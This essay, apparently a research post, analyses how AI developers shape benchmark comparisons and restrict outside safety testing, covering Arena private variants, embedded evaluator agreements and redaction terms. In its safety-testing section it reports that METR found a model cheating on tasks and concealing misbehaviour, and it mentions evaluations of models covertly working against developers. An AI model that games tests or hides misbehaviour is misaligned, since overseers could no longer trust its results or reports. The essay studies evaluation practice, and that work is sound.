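The number of tests may explain this. A company with a 50% chance of winning each of five independent tests has a 97% chance of winning at least one. If customers mostly hear about the wins, a company can enter a close race and still expect to have something to advertise. A single overall ranking, like the one for law schools, gives each entrant only one chance to win. The prediction about close races may therefore still hold for single rankings, but the chip case doesn't support it.

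The prediction that challengers enter even when they expect to lose fares worst. AMD and Google were the challengers, and they stayed away from tests that Nvidia entered. The decision rule left out the cost of taking part. If entering costs c, a company needs a chance of winning greater than

(l + c − r) / (g + l)

With a cost of 6, the challenger in the earlier example needs a 58% chance of success, rather than 8%, to justify a comparison. A challenger that refuses because it can't spare the chips and engineers may therefore look the same as one that fears a bad result.

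The same cost would keep the leader in that example out, even if it were certain to win, because it gained only 2 from a victory. Since Nvidia keeps paying to enter, it must gain much more than that, or lose a lot by staying away. This counts against the premise that leaders have little to gain from comparison. Nvidia probably enters because it sells a new generation of chips every year. Its customers already trust the company, but they still need to know whether the new chip is worth buying. In November 2026, Nvidia used MLPerf to show that its latest system was up to twice as fast per chip as the one before. A frontier developer that often releases new models has a similar need to show improvement.

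These cases support the role of r, what an organisation loses by refusing, better than they support the rest of the argument. Snowflake published its own numbers only after a rival had published worse ones for Snowflake. Google sought the agent results when potential customers were asking for them. The law schools lost little by leaving because they left together and applicants could still find them in the ranking. In each case, the organisation's choice makes sense given what it would have lost by staying silent, whether or not it was the leader.

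It also mattered whether outsiders could produce the result without the organisation's help. Databricks could test Snowflake because Snowflake sold its service to the public, and *U.S. News* could rank Yale because accreditation rules had already made the data public. Hardly anyone outside Google could have run these tests on Ironwood before Google began selling it for other companies' inference. Similarly, hardly anyone outside an AI developer can test a model before its release.

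## How AI developers shape comparisons between models

Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but most people first see its scores in a table that its developer made. The developer picks the benchmarks and the rival models. It often also decides what tools the models may use, how many attempts they get, and which version of its own model to enter. Unlike a licence ban on benchmarking, these choices don't stop others from running their own tests, but they can bias the comparison in the developer's favour, in the way contest theory describes.

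### Which benchmarks get highlighted

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogues the 231 benchmarks mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. The most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 47% of the announcements, and the 15th most popular in 16%. A customer comparing two new models from their announcements may find few scores in common.

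Some of this variety has legitimate explanations. The sample includes models that generate images, audio or video, and developers have no reason to test these on competition mathematics. Benchmarks also become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum, so developers keep moving to new ones. About 60% of the benchmarks in the sample were published in 2024 or 2025, and new benchmarks start with few users.

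Tests that a developer wrote itself are a greater concern. Developers fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores, and OpenAI alone highlighted 10 of its own. A developer that writes a test decides what counts as a good answer, and can quietly drop the test if its model does badly. However, new abilities require new tests, and developers are often the first to need them.

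Developers also have some freedom in describing what a test measures. Only 54% of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, presented it as a test of coding. Others listed it under headings such as "reasoning", and xAI once used it to illustrate "cost-efficient intelligence".

The study doesn't suggest that leading developers are the most selective about benchmarks. Of the benchmarks highlighted for closed models, which people can't download, 24% appeared in only one closed-model release. For downloadable models the figure was 39%, even though there were nearly three times as many releases in which a benchmark could have reappeared. The strongest models are mostly closed, so if status made developers more selective, we would expect the figure for closed models to be higher.

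None of the 231 benchmarks addressed safety, so the developers weren't competing on safety results in public. They may still have had such results, because Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the technical documents where developers usually put them.

### Rivals in the launch tables

A developer can also leave its strongest rival out of its published comparisons. OpenAI did this in December 2025, when it released GPT-5.2 soon after Google's Gemini 3. According to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after "code red" Google threat alert*, the launch page had no benchmarks comparing the two models and focused on improvements over OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI did show reporters some scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the omission was evidently more a choice about advertising than an attempt at secrecy.

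More often, developers do include rivals in their comparisons. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it published a table comparing the model with "other leading models". In one of the results, reported by The Decoder, Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software engineering tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of a set of paid freelance projects and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on about 21%. A developer risks nothing by publishing results like these. Google's November 2025 table for Gemini 3 Pro did include a narrow loss, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 ahead by 77.2% to 76.2% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

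The best evidence against the hypothesis comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released on 3 September 2026. The announcement's tables cover 40 tests and include three Claude models and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. At least one of these rivals has a score on 27 of the tests, and a Claude model beats Astra on five of those.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Best Claude model shown |
|---|---|---|
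| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67.0 | 68.1 |
| FrontierCode 1.1, extended set | 64.5% | 64.9% |
| FrontierCode 1.1, main set | 53.3% | 53.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% |

The first row fits awkwardly with the announcement's opening claim that Astra is "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* also reports that OpenAI presented the model as outperforming every rival. If OpenAI had only wanted to protect that claim, it could have cut five rows from the 40-row table, and few readers would have noticed.

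Including these losses counts for more if leaving them out would have hidden something. Artificial Analysis is an outside firm that publishes its own index, so anyone could have looked up those two results. The FrontierCode losses are tiny. Admitting a few defeats also makes the other 22 rows more believable. But the gap of almost 8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, is a real concession.

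Thirteen tests have no rival score. OpenAI says in a note that it left the Claude Fable models out of three biology and chemistry tests because they refuse most of the questions. Claude Opus 5 has no score on those tests either, and OpenAI doesn't say why in the note. Rivals are also missing from five of the six alignment tests, although one of the five depends on a safety feature of OpenAI's software. Google's only model in the comparison is from its faster, cheaper Flash line and has scores on just eight tests.

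Running a rival's model can be expensive. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that running Claude Fable 5 at full effort on CursorBench, a coding test, costs $17.32 per task, compared with $8.23 for Opus 5. At the higher price, five runs of a 500-task benchmark would cost about $43,000, and doing the same for 40 benchmarks of that size would cost about $1.7 million. That would be a serious obstacle for a university or a small developer, but hardly for OpenAI. Prices are also falling. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic charges 20% less per token for these models than for the previous versions.

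A cheaper option is to copy the score that the rival published. But the rival may have run the test differently.

### One benchmark, many set-ups

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix real problems in open-source software. For a time it was the standard way to compare coding ability, and the leading developers all reported scores on it, but they ran it differently.

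| Model | How its developer ran the test |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 of the 500 tasks, with a command line, a file editor and a planning tool |
| Claude 4 | All 500 tasks, without the planning tool and with reasoning turned off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Apparently the same set-up, averaged over 5 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning turned on, averaged over 25 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Maximum reasoning effort, averaged over 5 runs |
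| OpenAI's models from o3-mini onwards | 477 tasks, averaged over 4 runs where OpenAI gave details |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently all the tasks, averaged over 10 runs |

Leaving out tasks can matter when models' scores are close. A model that solves 80% of 477 tasks would score between 76.3% and 80.9% on the full 500, depending on how it did on the other 23. Reasoning and tools can also change which tasks a model solves. The number of runs matters less, since averaging more runs makes a score steadier but not higher.

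Anthropic restored the 11 missing tasks, removed a tool and turned off reasoning all at once, which it probably would not have done if it had been adjusting the test to flatter itself. OpenAI made a similar change on an AIME mathematics test. It scored o1 on the most common of 64 answers but o3 on the most common of only 8, which if anything makes a good score harder to get. Some of these changes probably come from engineers working to a launch deadline. A shared protocol would remove the doubt about developers' motives, but OpenAI has since concluded that SWE-bench Verified is no longer a meaningful measure of coding ability.

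The footnotes to the Astra tables also disclose two choices that could help OpenAI and one that helps Anthropic. On FrontierCode, which tests whether a model's code meets the standards of a real project, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to write "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says that its coding product uses a similar instruction and that it didn't tune the wording to the test. On ExploitGym, a hacking test, OpenAI lifted a six-hour time limit for its own models, which it says made little difference. But it helped Anthropic on the same test by crediting Claude Fable with the scores of Claude Mythos, which is the same model with fewer safeguards.

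A developer can make a new model look better through its choice of test set-up for the old one. On OpenAI's newest exploit test, Astra scored 39% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%, a sevenfold improvement. According to a footnote, a cap on the number of steps had lowered Sol's score, and Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Measured against that score, the improvement is a little over threefold.

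Few reported benchmark results include all the basic settings someone would need to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. *Evaluation Cards*, a survey covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results, found that at least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of its combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the survey had reports from both the developer and an outsider. On average, the outsiders' records gave 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' gave none. The survey collects results from databases and leaderboards, so it may have missed settings published in other documents.

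When more than one organisation had reported a score for the same model and metric, the scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. That threshold does not account for chance. For example, OpenAI's table gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 21.4% on Terminal-Bench-Science, whereas Anthropic's own table, as reproduced by Vellum, gives it 24.7%. Each score has a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points, so chance could explain the gap. The gap is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI marked down a rival's model, especially as OpenAI gave Claude Opus 5 a higher score than Anthropic did.

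In the survey, developers were the only source for 15.1% of the reported pairs on benchmarks for AI agents, but for only 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The survey covers only published results, so it can't show what developers found in private or what happens before release.

### Which model is being tested

Customers don't always get the model used in a comparison. Anthropic sells one model under two names, Fable for everyone and Mythos for approved users. At the June launch, Fable 5 passed requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it would tell users each time.

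Benchmarks aren't typical sessions, however. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model, and that even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model had answered. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Anthropic had a good safety reason for the arrangement, which probably lowered Fable's scores in outside tests, so this is poor evidence of a company protecting its status. But the arrangement made Anthropic's figures harder for outsiders to check.

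In April 2025, Meta entered one version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena, the public voting site now called Arena, and released a different one. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, writes that Meta had tuned the Arena version specifically for the leaderboard. When that version was asked for the time, it gave several bulleted options with bold text and emojis.

### Twenty-seven chances at the leaderboard

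Meta had also privately tested many other versions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined several sources covering 2 million Arena votes, 243 models and 42 developers. To find unreleased models competing under disguised names, they collected random match-ups from the site between January and March 2025. They counted 27 from Meta, all in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had 43 if the separate leaderboard for models that handle images is included. The startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none.

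Arena publishes a score only for the model the developer releases, so a developer can test many variants, release the one that scores best, and never reveal how the others did.

This raises the expected score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each of *n* variants has a true score of 1,300, and chance in the voting adds an error that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected score of the best one is

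1,300 + m × σ

where m is the average size of the largest of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Variants tested | m | Expected boost if σ = 10 | Expected boost if σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 11 |

If 27 variants each have a true score of 1,300 and an error of 10 points, the highest score should be about 1,320, with the extra 20 points due to luck. The chance that none of the 27 scores above 1,300 is about 1 in 134 million.

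Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a developer that picks the best of many scores benefits from that noise. Arena's better argument is that the benefit is small and temporary. It put the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the last entry in the table. New votes dilute the boost, so about half of it remains once a model collects another 3,000 votes after release. Arena also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models at once, it would label the score "provisional"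 until 2,000 new votes had come in.

The paper's simulation produced a much larger boost, about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary box in the paper gives 100 points for 10. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. A 50-point boost requires a spread of about 27 points, far more than chance alone would produce after a few thousand votes.

But real variants differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and random error has one of 10, the best of 27 should score about 45 points above the average variant. About 36 of those points would be a real advantage with Arena's voters and 9 would be luck. Arena considers the real advantage good because it helps developers find their best models. But voters' favorite variant may not be the most useful one, as the emoji-filled answers suggest. The programmer Simon Willison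 also complained that Arena's first replies avoided the main issue, which was that developers could hide the scores of all the variants they rejected.

Even a 10-point boost can matter, because the top models are so close together. Hays and colleagues found that the first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 56 points on Arena's scale.

Large developers also got more of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's match-ups, which they can use for training. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. It also said that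 it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience, so a leading developer can gain an advantage without trying to influence the comparison.

Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. They also disagreed about whether large companies got special treatment. The researchers thought only some developers knew they could test models privately. Arena said private testing was open to everyone under a policy that had been public since March 2024. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

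If that is right, OpenAI tested only three or four, at a time when it, Google and xAI were trading first place. Google tested more, but Meta, which was trying to catch up, tested by far the most. Private testing therefore looks more like a low-risk gamble than a way for leaders to protect their status, and the companies with the most to gain from a high rank have the most reason to try it.

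## How developers limit outside safety testing, and whether status explains it

Outsiders still need the developer's consent to test a model's safety before release. Developers allowed far more testers in 2026 than in 2024, and the terms they negotiated give some idea of what they want to protect.

### From occasional tests to contracts

METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. Over the next year it seemed to get no similar access, and other outside evaluators had little access. Google gave several outside groups a February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for a number of weeks. They could turn off its safety filters but couldn't look inside the model.

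By mid-2025, outside testing was a normal part of a major OpenAI release. In a survey reply to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers of its o3 model. The testers received early versions as well as the final candidate.

That summer OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's released models and published the results. According to VentureBeat, one finding was that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, meaning it behaved more as its developer and users would want. So Anthropic made public a result that favoured its closest rival.

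OpenAI's contracts with outside testers gave it a lot of control over publication. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces some of the clauses. Under one, testers needed written approval before publishing anything, and anything they discovered by using an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information. Another made the terms of the agreement confidential, so testers could not freely tell readers what restrictions they were under. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

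METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications teams to publish its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The informal understanding was that these teams would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

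The report that OpenAI approved was unflattering. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. It estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success, but considered neither figure reliable. It also reported that the model had concealed misbehaviour.

This counts against the idea that OpenAI used its veto to protect its reputation. But METR's overall judgement was reassuring, partly because OpenAI had caught these problems and told METR about them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what it would have done if METR had reported that the model was too dangerous to release.

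### Promises of independence, then a negotiation

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in had become public and as worry about catastrophic risks grew, both companies promised outsiders much more access. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged "employee-like access."

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI called for "editorial independence" a few days later. But on 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The sources said the companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets.

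The companies' positions seem to have shifted during the talks. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all its work. It said that evaluators it already knew decided for themselves what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could tell readers when the cuts were large.

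These replies are compatible with much of what the sources said. A company with the right to approve reports has editorial control, even if it means to use that right only for a while. But removing a confidential detail is different from changing a conclusion, and Amodei had promised freedom only for "key findings". However, a key finding may be hard to believe without the confidential evidence behind it.

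### What the agreements allow

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six METR staff working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, including METR.

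| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Scope of the work |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, including how far AI is speeding up its research | Employee-like access for six people |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models and records |
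| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly produces findings for OpenAI's own researchers |

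OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second project, to test how well OpenAI monitors its models.

OpenAI and Anthropic can both redact confidential material. Apollo at OpenAI and METR at Anthropic can tell readers how redactions affect their conclusions. The terms Mowshowitz quotes also bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it in some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

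Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the strictest published limit on outside testing. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

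Developers can delay reports as well as redact them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for "responsible disclosure periods", and OpenAI can ask assessors to postpone publication. Software companies commonly use such delays to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. METR published two reports on 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the access, so any review there was fairly quick.

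Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think OpenAI's arrangements fall far short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Even those two face limits. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

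OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce already plans a broader assessment in early 2027, but it says its current access is not comparable to an employee's.

These terms are narrower in scope than Altman promised, but they give evaluators more freedom to publish than the 2025 contracts did. An evaluator can now describe the restrictions placed on it, and OpenAI has agreed not to remove a finding just because it looks bad.

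### The models withheld from the UK institute

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The UK AI Security Institute had typically tested new models before release, but reportedly did not receive these. Kelly (2026) also reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

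Politico, whose reporting Kelly summarises, found that the White House had asked both companies to hold the models back. Without that context, this looks like two leading companies avoiding an independent tester. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and US officials wanted to review the models before foreign partners saw them. A senior official said this was the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies".

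So the case does not show that the companies were protecting their status. Two rivals acted the same way at the same time because of a request that would have applied whatever test results they expected. Another government was also still due to test them. Neither company had confirmed the account when Kelly's article appeared.

A company that wanted to avoid the UK institute might have welcomed the White House's request. Its behaviour after the US review ended would be better evidence of its motives, because the request could no longer explain a refusal to give the institute its models.

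### What each explanation predicts

Status is only one possible reason for limiting outside tests. The others make different predictions, though they overlap.

| Explanation | What a developer would be expected to do |
|---|---|
| Status | Remove embarrassing findings and resist more as its standing rises |
| Trade secrets | Remove technical details that would help a rival, whether or not they are flattering |
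| Leaks by evaluators | Restrict where evaluators work and which rivals they can work for |
| Security | Keep models and dangerous details on protected systems |
| Legal exposure | Avoid creating written evidence that a court or regulator could use |
| Cost | Refuse when it can't spare the staff or computing, and agree once it can |
| Speed | Limit tests that could hold up a launch, but not longer studies |
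| Government instruction | Change course suddenly, along with other developers in the same country |

Trade secrets explain fairly well why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence about AI speeding up research. However, METR was also able to publish a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic on the same day as the redacted assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

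Anthropic kept the evidence out and let the criticism in, the opposite of what a company mainly concerned with its reputation would have tried to do. It may have had no choice, however, once it had given up its veto. In that case, the evidence against the status explanation is Anthropic's decision to sign an agreement without a veto.

The criticism was also partly flattering, because a model that comes close to automating AI research is alarming but suggests that its developer is ahead. Investors may have read METR's findings differently from the people who, according to NPR, responded by calling for new regulation. The case is therefore a weaker test of the two motives than it first appears.

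METR's earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives clearer evidence. Anthropic showed METR five passages it had cut from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. If Anthropic had cut the passages because they were embarrassing, it would have had little reason to show them to an outsider who was about to publish a review. Protecting trade secrets or security is a better explanation, because METR could see the material without passing it on to competitors.

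Redactions may also remove less than people fear. In its early-2026 exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, apart from what the report noted. This was true of Meta as well as the three companies with stronger models, so there was little difference between them for status to explain.

#### Leaks and security

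Some of the proposed restrictions closely match the fear of leaks. According to Reuters, the two sides discussed having the company's employees watch embedded evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Neither rule would keep an embarrassing finding out of a report. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if the second rule exists, it must apply to individuals rather than organisations.

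Having an employee in the room might also make other staff less frank. A rule meant to prevent leaks can therefore protect a company's reputation too, and outsiders can't infer the motive from that effect alone.

Security is also a reasonable concern. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

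The risk of model theft could justify making evaluators work on the developer's premises and equipment, as both companies do. It can't explain why OpenAI restricts conversations between evaluators and employees who are already in the same building, since these conversations don't increase that risk.

#### Rules about employees and lawyers

The rule on employees' statements is the hardest of OpenAI's terms to explain as a way to protect trade secrets. OpenAI can already redact confidential information, so it doesn't need a separate power to decide whether Apollo may use what an employee said. The rule might prevent errors, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of what happened. It might also keep a damaging remark out of a report. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which makes the rule less useful for hiding bad news, although readers would not learn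 what the news was.

OpenAI's ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models is similar. It covers every result, even those that would reveal little to a rival. OpenAI may think that any information about an unreleased model helps competitors, or it may want to avoid bad publicity about a model that customers can't use. But it will let its board committee read the results, which a company trying to hide a problem would be less likely to do.

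The risk of lawsuits could explain both restrictions, since a written finding or an employee's recorded doubt could become evidence. OpenAI's lawyers were involved in approving METR's June report, which fits this explanation, but they would also review the report if confidentiality were the only concern. One clause OpenAI published in 2025 ended confidentiality for most information after two years but protected trade secrets for as long as they remained secret. A company worried mainly about lawsuits or embarrassment would probably have wanted to keep the other information confidential for longer.

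#### Cost, speed and the government

Cost explains the sparse access of 2024 better than the restrictions of 2026. Anthropic said that its early work with METR had required significant science and engineering support while both organisations were growing quickly. By September 2026 it could afford much more. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. A developer that can spend this much is unlikely to refuse a few more outside testers for lack of money, though a small developer still might.

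The pressure to launch quickly can explain why testers get only a few days with a model before its release. It doesn't explain the limits on Apollo's project, which lasts four months and isn't tied to a launch. It also doesn't explain redactions, since a company in a hurry would rather not spend time reviewing a report.

Government instruction explains almost all of the UK case but very little of the other restrictions. Governments can also push developers toward outside evaluation. Anthropic says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed in September, commits companies to working with external auditors or evaluators.

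Status therefore isn't needed to explain most of the known restrictions. It may still be a reason for controlling employees' statements and for giving assessors less access than Altman had promised. Legal caution is a plausible alternative in both cases, and so is inexperience, since OpenAI had only recently begun to invite people in on these terms.

### Are leaders more closed than their followers?

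The hypothesis predicts differences between companies, so restrictions at Anthropic and OpenAI are weak evidence for it unless their weaker rivals accept more testing. Two indexes allow a rough comparison. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by a group led from Stanford University, scores developers on how much they disclose about data, computing power, testing, use and other matters. For the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices. The scores below come from the December 2025 editions.

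| Developer | Transparency score out of 100 | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ |
| Google | 41 | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D |
| Meta | 31 | D |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− |
| xAI | 14 | D |

The three companies with the strongest reputations did best on both measures. OpenAI led DeepSeek by only three points in transparency but by a wide margin in safety grades. By these measures, leaders are more open than their nearest followers, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

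However, the most transparent companies, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), were not leaders. They sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for detailed documentation before they buy, and they have no lead at the frontier to protect. Anthropic looks open compared with xAI but secretive compared with IBM. The comparison with xAI is more relevant to status because xAI also competes at or near the frontier, whereas IBM has a different kind of business.

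Changes over time don't support the hypothesis either. Meta's transparency score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, and French developer Mistral's fell from 55 to 18, though neither company was rising to the top of the field then. The index's questions also changed, so some of the fall may not reflect changes in the companies' behaviour.

Neither index directly measures how willing a company is to accept a test it can't control. A developer can earn marks by describing its own tests thoroughly. The July 2025 edition of the safety index comes closer. It found that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities, but this includes tests the companies ran themselves.

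The indexes can also make some followers look more closed than they are. DeepSeek and Alibaba let people download many of their models. Anyone with enough computing power can then test those models, remove their safeguards and publish the results without asking permission. The developer gives up almost all control over testing after release, even if it writes little about its own safety work. But outsiders can't learn from a downloaded model what the company did before release or how it uses stronger models internally.

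### If leaders do admit more testing

If Anthropic and OpenAI do accept more outside testing than most of their weaker rivals, the simple claim that status makes a company refuse is wrong. But the incentives behind that claim could still matter, because status may also make refusal more damaging to the company.

Journalists, governments and employees watch leading developers closely, while a less prominent developer can decline a test without anyone noticing. Under the decision rule, a large enough difference in attention could make leaders accept more tests than other developers, even if leaders had the most to lose from failing one.

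Leaders may also have more money for testing, better results to show, or more capable models that evaluators have a stronger reason to ask to test. A follower whose model can't do anything dangerous may see little point in paying for a test to confirm that. These explanations are hard to separate with only seven companies, most of which differ in country, size and business model as well as status.

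Following the same companies over time avoids some of these problems. Anthropic and OpenAI were much larger and better known in late 2026 than in 2024, and Reuters reports that AI companies were by then seeking trillion-dollar valuations. The two companies should have become more afraid of a bad result, but they gave more outsiders access and gave up some control over publication. However, they did so soon after the Hugging Face incident, when refusing would have been unusually damaging, and OpenAI made its pledge after its closest rival had made a similar one.

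A period with less public attention would be a better test. If both companies keep widening evaluators' access then, they must see some value in it beyond avoiding criticism. If they reduce access again while their standing stays high, that would suggest they had allowed it to avoid the consequences of refusing.

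## Raising the cost of refusing a test

A leading developer that stands to lose more than it gains from a test will usually refuse it unless refusing also harms the developer. Outsiders can make refusal harmful in several ways, ranging from mild measures that need no cooperation from the developer to the harshest, a law that stops it from releasing an untested model.

### Testing without permission

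Once a model is on sale, outsiders may be able to test it without the developer's help. Suppose that when a developer refuses a test, outsiders can run the same test with probability q. In the decision rule, this has the same effect as dividing r, the cost of refusal, by 1 − q. The leader in the earlier example loses 1 by refusing and needs a 75% chance of winning to take part. If outsiders can run the test 80% of the time, the leader needs only a 42% chance. At 90%, it takes part however poor its chances, because refusing hardly protects it.

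Outsiders have the most freedom to test a model when they can download it. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on processors it controlled. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On its own benchmarks, some of them unpublished, CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the frontier. An American government body may prefer a Chinese model to do badly, but CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly.

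Most of the strongest models run only on servers that the developer or its partners control, so a company could recognise a tester's account and give it better service than other customers. Artificial Analysis, which measures the speed of AI services as well as the quality of models, guards against this by opening anonymous accounts. Its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* forbids companies to give Artificial Analysis' traffic special hardware or a different version of the model. Artificial Analysis can remove a company that breaks these terms from the rankings or tell the public. A company that wants to avoid comparison may not mind losing its place in a ranking, so the threat of publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

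### Why carmakers cooperate

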